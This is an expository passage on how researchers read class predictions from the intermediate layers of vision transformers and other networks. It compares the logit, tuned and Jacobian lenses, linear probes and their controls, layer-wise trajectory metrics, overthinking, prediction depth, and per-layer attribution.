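The tuned lens keeps the model's final classifier $W$ and trains only a converter in front of it. For each layer, the converter consists of a square matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$:

$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{LN}_f(A_l x_l + b_l)\big).$$

In the dog and cat example, $A_1$ would swap the two entries, and $b_1$ would be zero. If $A_l$ leaves every state unchanged and $b_l$ is zero, the formula is the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues start training from these values.

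The training target is the model's own output. With $p$ for the probabilities after the last block, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q_l$ is from $p$:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_{l,c}}\right].$$

The true label does not appear in this formula, which affects the loss a readout receives. In the worked example, the model's final probabilities for a photograph of a dog were about 0.55 for dog, 0.41 for wolf and 0.045 for cat. The losses below, in natural logarithms, are for three possible readouts of an earlier state under each objective.

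| Readout (dog, wolf, cat) | Loss for a probe | Loss for a tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain of dog (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 1.26 |
| Undecided (one third each) | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| Same as the model's output (0.55, 0.41, 0.045) | 0.60 | 0 |

Near-certainty about the correct answer scores best under the probe's objective but worst of the three under the tuned lens's, because the model itself assigned wolf a substantial probability. If the model had predicted "wolf", a perfect tuned lens would predict "wolf" too.

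If a model is 85 per cent accurate, its prediction matches the true label on 85 per cent of images, so average curves from probes and tuned lenses could look much alike. The curves should separate on the misclassified images, which are the ones to plot when the question is what the model was about to predict rather than what a researcher could have extracted.

Belrose and colleagues argue that when a lens is trained to copy the model's output, training does not reward it for extracting more than the model has learned. This is an advantage over training on labels, but the lens can still rely on information that the model doesn't use to reach its answer. Suppose the class token after block 4 contains a hint of "dog" that no later layer uses, while the answer reaches the last block through the image tokens. The hint still predicts the output, so the lens will learn to use it. This is a realistic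 concern for vision transformers, since *Lab Note* reports that shuffling early class tokens between images had little effect on the answers.

Belrose and colleagues checked for the problem in language models. They found the directions in a state that most affect the tuned lens's output, removed them from the model's own states, and let the model finish its computation. Removing these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. The tuned lens also gave much less biased predictions than the logit lens and produced sensible words at the layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B where the logit lens had failed.

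No one appears to have published a test of a tuned lens on a vision transformer that classifies images. The closest method is the refinement module of Naseer and colleagues, but it also uses the image tokens.

Some of the lens's practical advantages would be smaller in such a model. A language model may have 50,000 to 250,000 output words, so a converter with D × D entries is far smaller than a new output matrix. But for a ViT-B with 1,000 classes, the converter has about 591,000 numbers and the probe has 769,000. For a ViT-L, whose states have 1,024 entries, the converter is slightly larger than the probe. There could also be less training data. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 65 million states per layer, while ImageNet's training set provides roughly 1.3 million class tokens.

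### The Jacobian lens

A different way to account for the skipped blocks is to measure what they do to small changes. Shift one entry of the state after block $l$ slightly, run the remaining blocks, and note how much each entry of the final state moves. The table of all these responses is the Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged it over token positions and 1,000 texts and put the average in place of the missing layers:

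$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_L}{\partial x_l}\right], \qquad q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{LN}_f(J_l x_l)\big).$$

The method averages Jacobians across inputs because the Jacobian for a single input mixes a state's general effect with how the model uses that state in that particular context. It uses only derivatives of the existing model and needs no labels or training.

An average can be wrong for every individual case. For example, if a state has one entry and the later blocks triple positive values but leave negative ones unchanged, the derivative is 3 for positive states and 1 for negative ones. If the two are equally common, the lens uses their average, 2. It turns a state of 1 into 2, where the model would produce 3, and a state of −1 into −2, where the model would produce −1.

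Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when the average is still the right choice. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the matrix found by a least-squares fit from intermediate to final states. Otherwise the two differ, and no matrix can reproduce the nonlinear part of what the later layers do. In Qwen3-8B, a language model, both kinds of error shrank in layers closer to the output. This is consistent with what Gurnee and colleagues observed, that the readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of a model. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) challenges the Gaussian argument because transformer states are known to be far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

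Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens also misses constants added by later blocks. A constant does not vary with small changes in the state, so it does not appear in the Jacobian. In the earlier example, where block 3 adds the same amount for every image, the Jacobian lens would still put wolf ahead after block 2 if we ignore normalisation. A tuned lens would learn the constant as part of $b_2$.

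Subtracting the average state before reading a layer probably matters for images. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to models that answer questions about pictures, including the vision encoder that processes the picture first. The same words ranked near the top for different images and pushed down the name of the object. They therefore subtracted the average state over a set of ordinary photographs before applying the lens, assuming that the states share a large component unrelated to any one image.

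Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has a published application to vision transformer classifiers. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed it for 19 of them, ranging from 5.7 million to 632 million parameters, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They took derivatives of the final class token with respect to the image tokens. The resulting matrix includes what later attention layers carry from a patch to the class token, which multiplying directly by the class rows leaves out.

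Multiplying a class row by this matrix gives a direction in the intermediate state that should raise that class's score. Murphy and Brostow tested such directions by adding them to the image tokens. In one experiment, they took directions from a language model and fitted a rotation to map them into the image classifier. They fitted the rotation on fewer than 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. Adding an object's rotated direction raised its class score above those of almost all other classes.

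The experiment shows that Jacobian directions can change a classifier's output. Tracing a trajectory also requires the lens to rank the classes correctly at each depth for an unaltered photograph, which the experiment does not establish. The lens uses responses to small changes to interpret the whole state, and adding a direction can have a strong effect even if few natural states contain it.

### Image tokens inside language models

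More comparisons between lenses exist for image tokens inside language models. In these systems, a vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, a small connecting network converts them, and a language model processes them together with text. The choice of lens can greatly change the layer at which recognition appears to start. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) compares two lenses on a single photograph of a dog on grass inside GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters. With the logit lens, "dog" becomes the top word on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. With the Jacobian lens, applied to the same states, "dog" is already the top word from layer 12, and the patches of grass still give "grass".

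A tuned lens did much less well in a similar setting. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses for four combinations of language model and vision encoder, on about 1.15 million image tokens from 2,000 pictures. They then showed GPT-5 each patch with its five highest-scoring words and counted the tokens for which at least one word fitted the picture.

| Language model and vision encoder | Logit lens (%) | Tuned lens (%) |
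|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B + SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B + DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-7B + SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| OLMo-7B + CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 |

The tuned lens was slightly better for one pair and worse for the other three. For OLMo with CLIP, it helped in early layers but lost 31 to 44 percentage points at layers 24 to 31. The tokens did contain recognisable content. Krojer and colleagues' proposed method compares each image token with stored states of words in real sentences, and it found a fitting word for 62 to 77 per cent of tokens in the same four pairs.

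We can infer little from these results about a tuned lens on the class token of an image classifier. The lens is trained to copy the model's final output at the same position, and at an image position that output is not used for anything. Krojer and colleagues trained the connecting network only on predictions of the caption's words. The model's output at a patch of sky may therefore be an arbitrary continuation, and a lens that copies it faithfully would then score badly with a judge looking for "sky". The late collapse fits this explanation, although they did not test it. In an image classifier, the output at the class token is the model's classification, so it is a sensible target for the lens.

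A tuned lens on the image tokens of such a classifier, however, could have the same problem, because the model was never trained to produce a class from their final states. The problem should be milder in a model that averages its image tokens, because each token's score at least contributes to the answer.

### How much of the work does the probe do?

A linear classifier with 768 inputs can fit a lot of noise. If 769 photographs are given random labels, some linear classifier will get every label right, unless the photographs' states happen to line up in a special way. On new photographs, that classifier would be right only about once in a thousand. Accuracy must therefore be measured on held-out data, because perfect accuracy on the training images doesn't show that the states contain class information.

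Even on held-out data, a probe can predict a class that the network has not yet recognised, because the probe can combine simple features itself. If the class token contained only the picture's average colour, a probe could still learn that very white pictures are often polar bears, and this would also work on new photographs.

Probing an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from such ingredients. A ViT-B/16 turns each patch of 768 numbers into a token of 768 numbers, and a random matrix of that size almost certainly loses no information. With small random weights, attention spreads fairly evenly over the patches, so the untrained class token receives something close to their average. A probe on it should beat chance wherever classes differ in colour or brightness. The fair measure of what training contributes is the difference in score between probes on the trained and untrained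 networks, with both probes trained on the same images. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Position* that even well-designed measures can lead researchers to accept structure no different from a random baseline.

Other controls come from language research, where probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. Probes with hidden layers tended to be less selective than linear ones because they had more capacity to memorise.

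The idea needs some adjustment for photographs, because if each photograph gets a random label, every probe scores at chance on held-out data, however powerful it is. One can instead sort the 1,000 classes into random groups and give all photographs of a class the same group. If a probe sorts classes into two random groups as well as it separates animals from vehicles, its success on animals and vehicles is no evidence that the network represents that distinction. This is a serious possibility with a linear probe, because in 768 dimensions it can separate the average states of 1,000 classes into almost any two groups, barring special arrangements of those averages. The control doesn't help when the probe's task is to identify the 1,000 classes themselves, because shuffling their names leaves the task exactly as hard.

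*Lab Note* includes no control with random groups or an untrained network for its probes, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy in its five curves comes from the probes. The rise in accuracy across blocks is stronger evidence about the network. Every block of a vision transformer has the same width, so the probe has the same number of trainable parameters at block 2 as at block 11. If both probes are trained equally carefully, a large difference in accuracy must come from the states. Convolutional networks don't guarantee this, because their layers often differ in size.

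None of these controls tests whether the network uses what the probe finds. Joshi and colleagues classify probe accuracy as an association, which can arise from a common cause. For example, an early block may send evidence for "dog" both to the class token, where the probe detects it, and to the image tokens, which carry it to the model's output. The probe could then predict that output perfectly from a token that had no influence on it. Something similar may have happened in Huang and Chang's counting model.

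The logit lens avoids the problem of a powerful new classifier but can miss information in another encoding. The alternatives make different trades.

| Readout | What it assumes | What it is fitted to | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The state already has the form that the final classifier expects | Nothing new | The final classifier can identify the class at that layer |
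| Linear probe | Weighted sums of the state's entries can separate the classes | True labels | The class is decodable, whether or not the model uses it |
| Tuned lens | A matrix and a constant can convert the state to its final form | The model's own output | The state predicts the model's eventual answer, right or wrong |
| Jacobian lens | Average responses to small changes can stand in for the later blocks | Derivatives of the model, without labels | The state points in a direction that, on average, raises the class's score |

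## How classes compete from layer to layer

Each of these readouts ranks the classes after every block. To compare thousands of images, researchers reduce each image's rankings to a few numbers, such as how often the top-ranked class changes and when it stops changing. Any faults in the readout carry over to these numbers. Some of the numbers are also biased towards one result by how they are defined, and we have to subtract that bias before attributing the result to the network.

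### Measuring a change of leader

The margin is the most direct measure. In the worked example, dog's margin over wolf went from −0.26 to −0.24 and then to +0.30. Another measure is the gap between the two highest logits, whichever classes they belong to. That gap was 0.16 after block 1, when cat came second, then 0.24 and 0.30. It grows steadily and does not show that dog overtook wolf.

Other measures need only the names of the leading classes. Beigelman and Freiman (2026), in *LogitDynamics*, define several for a sequence of $L+1$ readouts. Suppose that six readouts in a row put these classes first: wolf, fox, wolf, dog, dog, dog. Here $L$ is 5. Writing $c_\ell$ for the leader in readout $\ell$, the switch rate is the share of steps at which the leader changes:

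$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[c_\ell \neq c_{\ell+1}] = \frac{3}{5}.$$

The commitment depth is the first readout from which the leader stays the same through the final readout. In this sequence it is the fourth. Beigelman and Freiman subtract 1 and divide by $L$ to scale the result from 0 to 1, which gives 3/5 again. The two values agree only by coincidence, as the second row of the table below shows.

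Three different classes lead at some point. The entropy $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$ measures how evenly they share the lead, where $p(c)$ is the fraction of readouts in which class $c$ comes first. It is zero if one class leads throughout, and about 1.01 if the shares are 1/2 for dog, 1/3 for wolf and 1/6 for fox. Entropy ignores the order of the leaders, so a sequence in which they alternate to the end can have the same entropy as one that settles on one class halfway through.

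| Leading classes | Switch rate | Normalised commitment depth | Entropy of leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf, fox, wolf, dog, dog, dog | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1.01 |
| wolf, wolf, wolf, dog, dog, dog | 1/5 | 3/5 | 0.69 |
| dog, wolf, dog, fox, wolf, dog | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |

Another measure compares the K highest classes in neighbouring readouts. In each readout, a softmax over only those K logits gives the classes weights that sum to one. The measure then adds up the smaller of the two weights for each class that appears in both lists. If this sum is $I$, the overlap is $I/(2-I)$. Suppose K is 2 and the weights change from wolf 0.6 and dog 0.4 to dog 0.7 and fox 0.3. Only dog is in both lists, so $I$ is 0.4 and the overlap is 0.25.

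Unlike the switch rate, this overlap depends on the scale of the logits. If the logit for wolf exceeds the logit for dog by 1 in one readout and by 2 in the next, the overlap is 0.74, even though the ranking of the two classes is unchanged. Larger probe weights alone could produce that change.

The switch rate has a different weakness, because it counts a change of leading class equally whether the new leader is ahead by 0.01 or by 10. In *LogitDynamics*, the final readout comes from the model's own classifier, and the earlier ones come from linear probes, or heads, on the last $L$ blocks. In a standard class-token model, the last head and the model's classifier therefore score the same final state. If their top classes differ, the switch rate counts a change although no block has run in between, and the commitment depth reaches its maximum of 1.

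### Predicting errors from the trajectory

Beigelman and Freiman used these measures to predict which images a model misclassifies. They froze a ViT-Large and used validation images from ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. From each head and from the model's own classifier, they took the logit of the model's final answer and the K highest logits among the other classes. Five heads with K = 5 would give 36 numbers. They then appended seven measures of instability: the five described above, the share of readouts led by the class that leads most often, and the number of classes that ever enter the top K. They trained a linear classifier on the whole list to predict whether the model's answer was wrong.

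The predictor's score is the area under the precision-recall curve. If the images are ranked from most to least suspicious and those at the top are flagged, precision is the share of flagged images that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that are flagged. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking scores about the same as the model's error rate, so scores on different datasets are not comparable.

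| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.2034 | 0.0691 | 0.4450 |
| Entropy of the final probabilities | 0.5766 | 0.3967 | 0.7038 |
| Margin between the final top two | 0.5471 | 0.4197 | 0.6728 |
| Linear classifier on the final top-K logits | 0.6098 | 0.4164 | 0.7283 |
| Linear classifier on an intermediate state | 0.5420 | 0.3050 | 0.5736 |
| LogitDynamics | 0.6458 | 0.4430 | 0.7232 |

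LogitDynamics came first on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 and second on Places365. Its reported lead on CIFAR-100 is 0.0266 over the top-K logits, but the plain margin did slightly better than those, so the lead over the next-best method is 0.0233. This difference could be chance, because the CIFAR-100 test set contains 1,500 images, of which about 104 are errors, and the results have no error bars. The ImageNet result is more reliable because it is based on about 1,500 errors.

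Beigelman and Freiman tested what the instability measures contribute by removing them and keeping the logits. Within a dataset, including the measures lowered the score by 0.0107 on average, but it raised the score by 0.0155 when they trained the predictor on one dataset and tested it on another. They attribute the gain to these features capturing how stable the competition between classes is, which remains informative when the data change. It may also help that a switch rate of 3/5 means much the same with 100 classes as with 1,000, whereas patterns among logits may not. The researchers transferred only the error predictor between datasets. They trained new heads on the target dataset and rescaled the features with its statistics.

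The gain on ImageNet therefore probably comes from the heads' logits. These logits describe a trajectory, since the predictor can compute the final class's margin at each block and weight early and late margins differently. But the heads also add information unrelated to depth. On ImageNet they were trained on about 34,000 labelled validation photographs, which the top-K method did not use to train a second classifier. A second classifier can expose the first one's errors even if both use only the last block.

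Classifiers on different layers also tend to make different mistakes. In *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), classifiers on separate layers of a CLIP model shared relatively few errors. Their task was to distinguish AI-generated images from real ones, so the overlap may differ for ordinary classes.

Training several heads on the last block, each on different photographs, would show how much extra classifiers help without any trajectory through the layers. Beigelman and Freiman tried between 1 and 24 blocks, and the one-block version resembles this control. They report only the configuration that did best on validation images, so we cannot tell whether the trajectory adds anything beyond the effect of extra classifiers.

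### Whether first, second and third place settle in order

*Looking Beyond The Top-1* argues that transformers settle the first five places in the ranking in order. A place settles at the first layer after which its class no longer changes. The researchers applied the logit lens to the class token of ViT-L/16 for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared every pair of places that had settled before the last layer.

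A pair of places counts as an agreement if the higher place settled at an earlier layer, and as a disagreement if it settled later or at the same layer. The statistic is a strict form of Kendall's tau, calculated as the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. If first place settles at layer 15 and both second and third settle at layer 18, two pairs agree and the tied pair counts as a disagreement, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

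Tau averaged 0.149 over the images and was positive for 58.94 per cent of them. That average corresponds to agreement in about 57 per cent of an image's pairs. The researchers also shuffled the settling layers within each image 1,000 times, and the observed average was significantly higher than the shuffled ones (p < 0.001). So there is a loose tendency towards order.

The selection of images may account for part of this result. The study kept only images whose first place had settled within 85 per cent of the model's depth, or by layer 20 of 24, but set no such limit for the lower places. If every place settled at a random layer from 16 to 23, first place would settle strictly before second in 44 per cent of images. Discarding the images where first place settles after layer 20 would raise that figure to 62.5 per cent. Shuffling after the selection does not reproduce this rise, so the test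 could detect an order where none exists. However, the restriction only affects pairs that include first place. The study reports a close match between place and settling order over all five places, which the selection alone would not produce.

A simpler cause could be the spacing of the logits. If the top class's logit is far above the rest and the lower ones are close together, a small addition from a late block can swap fourth and fifth place without changing first. An untrained network might show the same pattern, and an untrained GPT2-XL, a language model, did. Its tau was 0.082 with random weights, compared with 0.187 after training, and the shuffling test was again significant. The study's conclusion is that the order is intrinsic to transformers. The comparison included no untrained vision transformer, so we don't know how much of the 0.149 depends on training.

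The proposed mechanism is that the network treats each place in the class ranking as a separate task, settling first place before moving on to second. A linear classifier supports this: from the ViT's class token, it correctly identified which of the five places would settle next in 63.8 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent by chance and 21.0 per cent for random vectors with matching mean and variance. The same kind of classifier also performed far above chance on the untrained GPT2-XL.

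In a second test, the researchers took an intermediate state from one image and inserted it at the next layer as the model processed another image with the same final class. The second image's leading class often settled immediately if the state came from after the first image's leading class had settled, but almost never if it came from earlier. By definition, a state from after the settling point already has the final class in the lead, and a state from the layer just before does not, so the result doesn't require a hidden switch between tasks.

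### An earlier lead after fine-tuning

A change in training can also shift the layer at which a class takes the lead. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 separately on six sets of 10,000 corrupted photographs, one for each of three levels of blur and three levels of noise. "Adversarial" here refers to these ordinary corruptions, not to images designed to fool the model. Fine-tuning on blur raised accuracy on 1,000 new blurred photographs from 64.9 per cent to between 72.5 and 75.3 per cent, and the strongest training blur gave the best result. Training on blur made almost no difference to accuracy on noise, and vice versa.

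On the type of corruption they were trained on, the tuned models ranked the correct class first at an earlier layer on average. The effect was larger for blur than for noise. This measure records the first layer where the correct class leads, even if it later loses the lead. For example, a photograph of a wolf whose leading class at successive layers was wolf, fox, wolf, dog, dog, dog would count as an early success.

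The two averages cover different sets of images. This probably makes the finding look weaker than it is, because the images that only the tuned model gets right are likely to be hard ones, where the correct class takes the lead only in late layers. Comparing only the images on which the correct class leads at some layer in both models would remove the doubt.

The study's use of the logit lens is a harder problem. If fine-tuning updated the blocks and the classifier together, it may have made the intermediate states more compatible with the classifier. The correct class would then lead at an earlier layer without being any easier to extract. Probes trained on both models could distinguish better alignment with the classifier from earlier recognition.

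### Correct midway and wrong at the end

The correct class can also take the lead at one layer and lose it later. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, call it overthinking whenever a network reaches the correct class before its last layer. They call the effect destructive if the final answer is wrong, whereas if it is still correct, the remaining layers have only wasted computation.

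They studied four convolutional networks with six internal classifiers each. One of these, a VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, misclassified 41 per cent of the test images. For 16 per cent of all test images, the final answer was wrong but at least one internal classifier was right. This destructive effect appeared in up to half of all errors across the networks and datasets.

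Reaching that 75 per cent requires knowing the correct answers, and indecision alone can inflate the figure. If images lay so close to the border between the correct class and another that each of the seven classifiers independently picked one of the two at random, about 98 per cent of the images the final classifier got wrong would have at least one correct internal answer ($1-(1/2)^6 = 0.984$). Real classifiers on one network are not independent, so the true share would be lower, but a correct internal answer still does not necessarily mean that the network recognised the class and then lost it.

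The confidence figures partly fit this explanation. The internal classifiers gave correct answers a probability of about 0.3 when the network's final answer was wrong and about 0.6 when it was right. When Kaya and colleagues stopped the unmodified VGG-16 at the first sufficiently confident classifier, accuracy rose from 58.6 to at most 60.4 per cent, recovering less than 2 of the 16 points.

Disagreement between the classifiers was a better warning of errors than low final confidence. Kaya and colleagues measured it by adding up the distances between the final probabilities and those of each internal classifier. Compared with the VGG-16's average correct answer, only 5.5 per cent of its errors showed less disagreement, while 24 per cent had higher final confidence.

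In some cases we know that the later layers cause the error. Kaya and colleagues examined a VGG-16 with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it classify any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On CIFAR-10 images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87 per cent of the time, the fifth 76, the sixth 38 and the final one 12. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) tested the cause directly in language models whose prompts contained wrong examples. Switching off only the attention heads in the late layers helped almost as much as stopping early, while switching off the MLP layers had a much smaller effect.

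There is less evidence for vision transformers. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) measures a recovery rate, the share of images misclassified by the last layer that intermediate layers classify correctly. The rate was higher when corrections came from many layers than when most came from a few, with a correlation of 0.87. The way the rate is defined makes some correlation likely, because layers that are right about different images correct more of the errors between them.

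Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many correct answers are lost in later layers. *LGViT* (2023) reports that internal classifiers after layers 5 and 10 of a ViT-B did 21.8 and 4.0 per cent worse on CIFAR-100 than the original classifier. A final classifier that is 4 points better than an earlier layer may correct that layer's answers on 9 per cent of all images but lose its correct answers on another 5 per cent. Stopping early can still lose more correct answers than it preserves, as with a ViT-B with early exits in *LGViT* that uses nearly a third less computation but has an accuracy of 87.5 per cent instead of 90.8.

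*Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (2023) uses a finer measure, the share of test images for which the true class's probability falls by more than a chosen amount as the network goes deeper. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 would count even though the class still has the highest probability. Without labels, one can instead track the class that the model predicts at its final layer.

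None of these figures distinguishes a change in the network from ordinary variation between trained probes. A researcher could measure that variation by training two probes on the same layer with different photographs and counting how often one is right where the other is wrong. Correct answers lost between layers would be evidence of a change in the network only if they exceeded that count.

### Prediction depth as a measure of difficulty

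If clear images settle early and confusing ones late, the settling point could measure how hard an image is. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, developed this idea with a readout that needs no trained classifier. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose states were most similar to the image's and took a vote among their class labels. An image's prediction depth is its commitment depth under this readout, the earliest layer from which every layer's vote matches the network's final answer.

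The experiments used two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and an MLP on four small-image datasets. Average depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST, a set of simple clothing pictures, and highest for CIFAR-100. Networks classified low-depth images correctly more often and learned them earlier in training. For a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, images with lower depth also tended to have larger final margins (correlation −0.70).

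Networks trained on different samples of the data also tended to agree on images with low depth, but they could agree on the wrong class. ResNet18 settled on "airplane" in its early layers for photographs of birds in flight against a blue sky. An error detector that treated early commitment as a sign of correctness would miss such errors.

Baldock and colleagues also looked for images with a high depth when the network had not trained on them and a low depth when it had. For the 100 clearest cases in CIFAR-10, the vote at layer 4 was right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the full ResNet18. The way the images were selected explains much of this apparently severe overthinking. A trained network gives nearly all its training images their true labels, so a low depth in training means that the neighbours already vote for the true class in the early layers. This selection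 method needs the labels, so it could not find such images among new photographs. Baldock and colleagues do not claim that a lower prediction depth is enough for good accuracy.

Their experiment with false labels gives better evidence that late layers can overturn a correct class. They gave 40 per cent of the training images random labels. In a VGG16, the votes for mislabelled images first favoured the original class and switched to the false label only in later layers. Here the switch has a clear cause, since training had forced the network to memorise the false labels.

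Prediction depth also depends on how the network was trained. Baldock and colleagues trained one network with a loss and an optimiser that did not encourage large margins. Its average final margin was about 0.0002, compared with 16 after ordinary training. The votes on training images became accurate only in the last layers. An image can therefore count as easy in one network and hard in another with the same design.

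Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens to compute prediction depth in language models. On every task they tried, examples with greater prediction depth tended to take longer to learn. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a tool for examining classifiers that shows prediction depth alongside disagreement among human annotators, treating difficulty for the model and difficulty for people as separate quantities.

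It is less clear whether vision transformers spread easy and hard images over their layers in the same way. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) measured accuracy at different layers using votes from the 200 nearest training images. Accuracy rose gradually through convolutional networks, but in vision transformers it rose quickly and then levelled off. In models that inherited pretrained weights only up to a certain layer, the plateau was associated with the first layer without them, so it may come from the starting weights as much as from the architecture. Predictions for individual images can also keep changing while overall accuracy stays flat, because gains on some images can balance losses on others.

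### Broad categories and fine ones

A broad category can never settle later than the fine class within it, because once the leading class stops changing, so does every category that contains it. Trajectories will therefore appear to show a network recognising an animal first, then a dog, and finally the breed, whatever the network does. For example, in the sequence wolf, fox, wolf, dog, dog, dog, every leading class belongs to the dog family, so the normalised commitment depth is 0 for the family and 3/5 for the class.

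A meaningless grouping can have a similar effect. If we put wolf and dog in group A and fox in group B, the sequence becomes A, B, A, A, A, A, with a depth of 2/5, which still looks earlier than 3/5.

Random groups can therefore serve as a control. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others, and compared these groups with random groups of the same sizes. A fully trained ViT-B/16 was 75.6 per cent accurate on the 1,000 classes, 97.1 per cent on the real groups and 86.3 per cent on the random ones.

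We can reproduce the figure for the random groups by assuming that errors fall on random classes. The probability that two classes drawn at random belong to the same group is about $0.522^2+0.398^2+0.080^2 = 0.44$. So 44 per cent of the model's errors should fall in the correct random group, which raises accuracy from 75.6 to 86.3 per cent. With the real groups, 88 per cent of errors fall in the correct one. Half of the improvement from 75.6 to 97.1 per cent therefore comes from having fewer categories.

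Malashin and colleagues' main result is that a ResNet-50 needed 6 passes through the training data to reach 95 per cent of its best accuracy on the real groups, but 64 on the random ones. They then used linear probes on the layers of a ResNet-50 to check whether broad groups also become recognisable at earlier layers than fine classes. Higher layers did better on both, and no intermediate layer recognised the broad groups nearly as well as the higher ones. The network learned broad categories earlier in training, but the probes do not show that its early layers are enough to recognise them.

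A weaker claim could still hold for vision transformers, that broad accuracy is further above its random baseline than we would expect from fine accuracy. In *Lab Note*, the logit lens was right about 10 per cent of the time at layer 5 of a ViT-B/16. If the classes were sorted randomly into three groups of these sizes, the same answers would fall in the right group about 49 per cent of the time, and always answering "artefact" would be right 52 per cent of the time. A broad accuracy of 50 per cent at that layer would therefore not be evidence for broad categories, but 80 per cent would be good evidence.

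The features inside vision transformers change with depth. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined four 12-block models and labelled 768 neurons in each block with words describing the images that activated them most. After discarding the less reliable labels, they had a little over 300 neurons per block. Colours were the main category in the first block, where 19 neurons in the model trained on labelled images were labelled "green". Objects, plants and animals dominated the late blocks.

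This progression from simple features to complex ones is different from a progression from broad classes to fine ones. "Green" is a simple feature, not a broad class that contains dogs, so the same neurons could exist in a network that starts distinguishing animals from artefacts at the same block as dogs from wolves.

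## Which attention and MLP layers supply the class evidence

A trajectory has one score per block, so it doesn't show whether a change came from the block's attention layer or its MLP layer. Both layers add their outputs to the same running vector, however, so we can score each output separately. For dog's margin over wolf, we multiply each output by the difference between the two class rows:

$$w_{\mathrm{dog}} - w_{\mathrm{wolf}} = (1, 0) - (0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, -0.6).$$

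In the worked example, block 3 added (1.8, −0.3) and turned wolf's lead of 0.24 into a lead of 0.30 for dog. Suppose attention supplied (1.5, −0.1) of this update and the MLP layer supplied (0.3, −0.2). Attention then adds 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 to dog's margin over wolf, and the MLP layer adds 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18.

| Source | Vector | Dog | Wolf | Dog minus wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after block 1 | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.76 | −0.26 |
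| Block 2 | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.68 | +0.02 |
| Block 3, attention | (1.5, −0.1) | 1.50 | 1.14 | +0.36 |
| Block 3, MLP | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.30 | 0.12 | +0.18 |
| Final state | (3, 0.5) | 3.00 | 2.70 | +0.30 |

The last column shows each layer's direct contribution to the margin. Attention adds five times as much as the MLP layer to dog's logit but only twice as much to the margin, because it also raises wolf's logit. The split also depends on the competing class. Against cat, attention contributes 1.6 to the margin and the MLP layer contributes 0.5.

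We can divide an attention output further, because it is a sum over heads $h$ and tokens $i$:

$$a_l = \sum_h \sum_i \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is the normalised token entering the layer, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to it, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. Multiplying one term by the difference between two class rows gives the direct contribution of one patch through one head.

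### What to hold fixed when the model normalises

The final layer normalisation divides the state by its standard deviation, which every layer's output affects. The logits are a sum of layer contributions only if this divisor is held constant, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes for language models. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt therefore record the mean and divisor from the model's normal run, fold the rescaling into the output matrix, and split the remaining constant equally among the terms of the sum.

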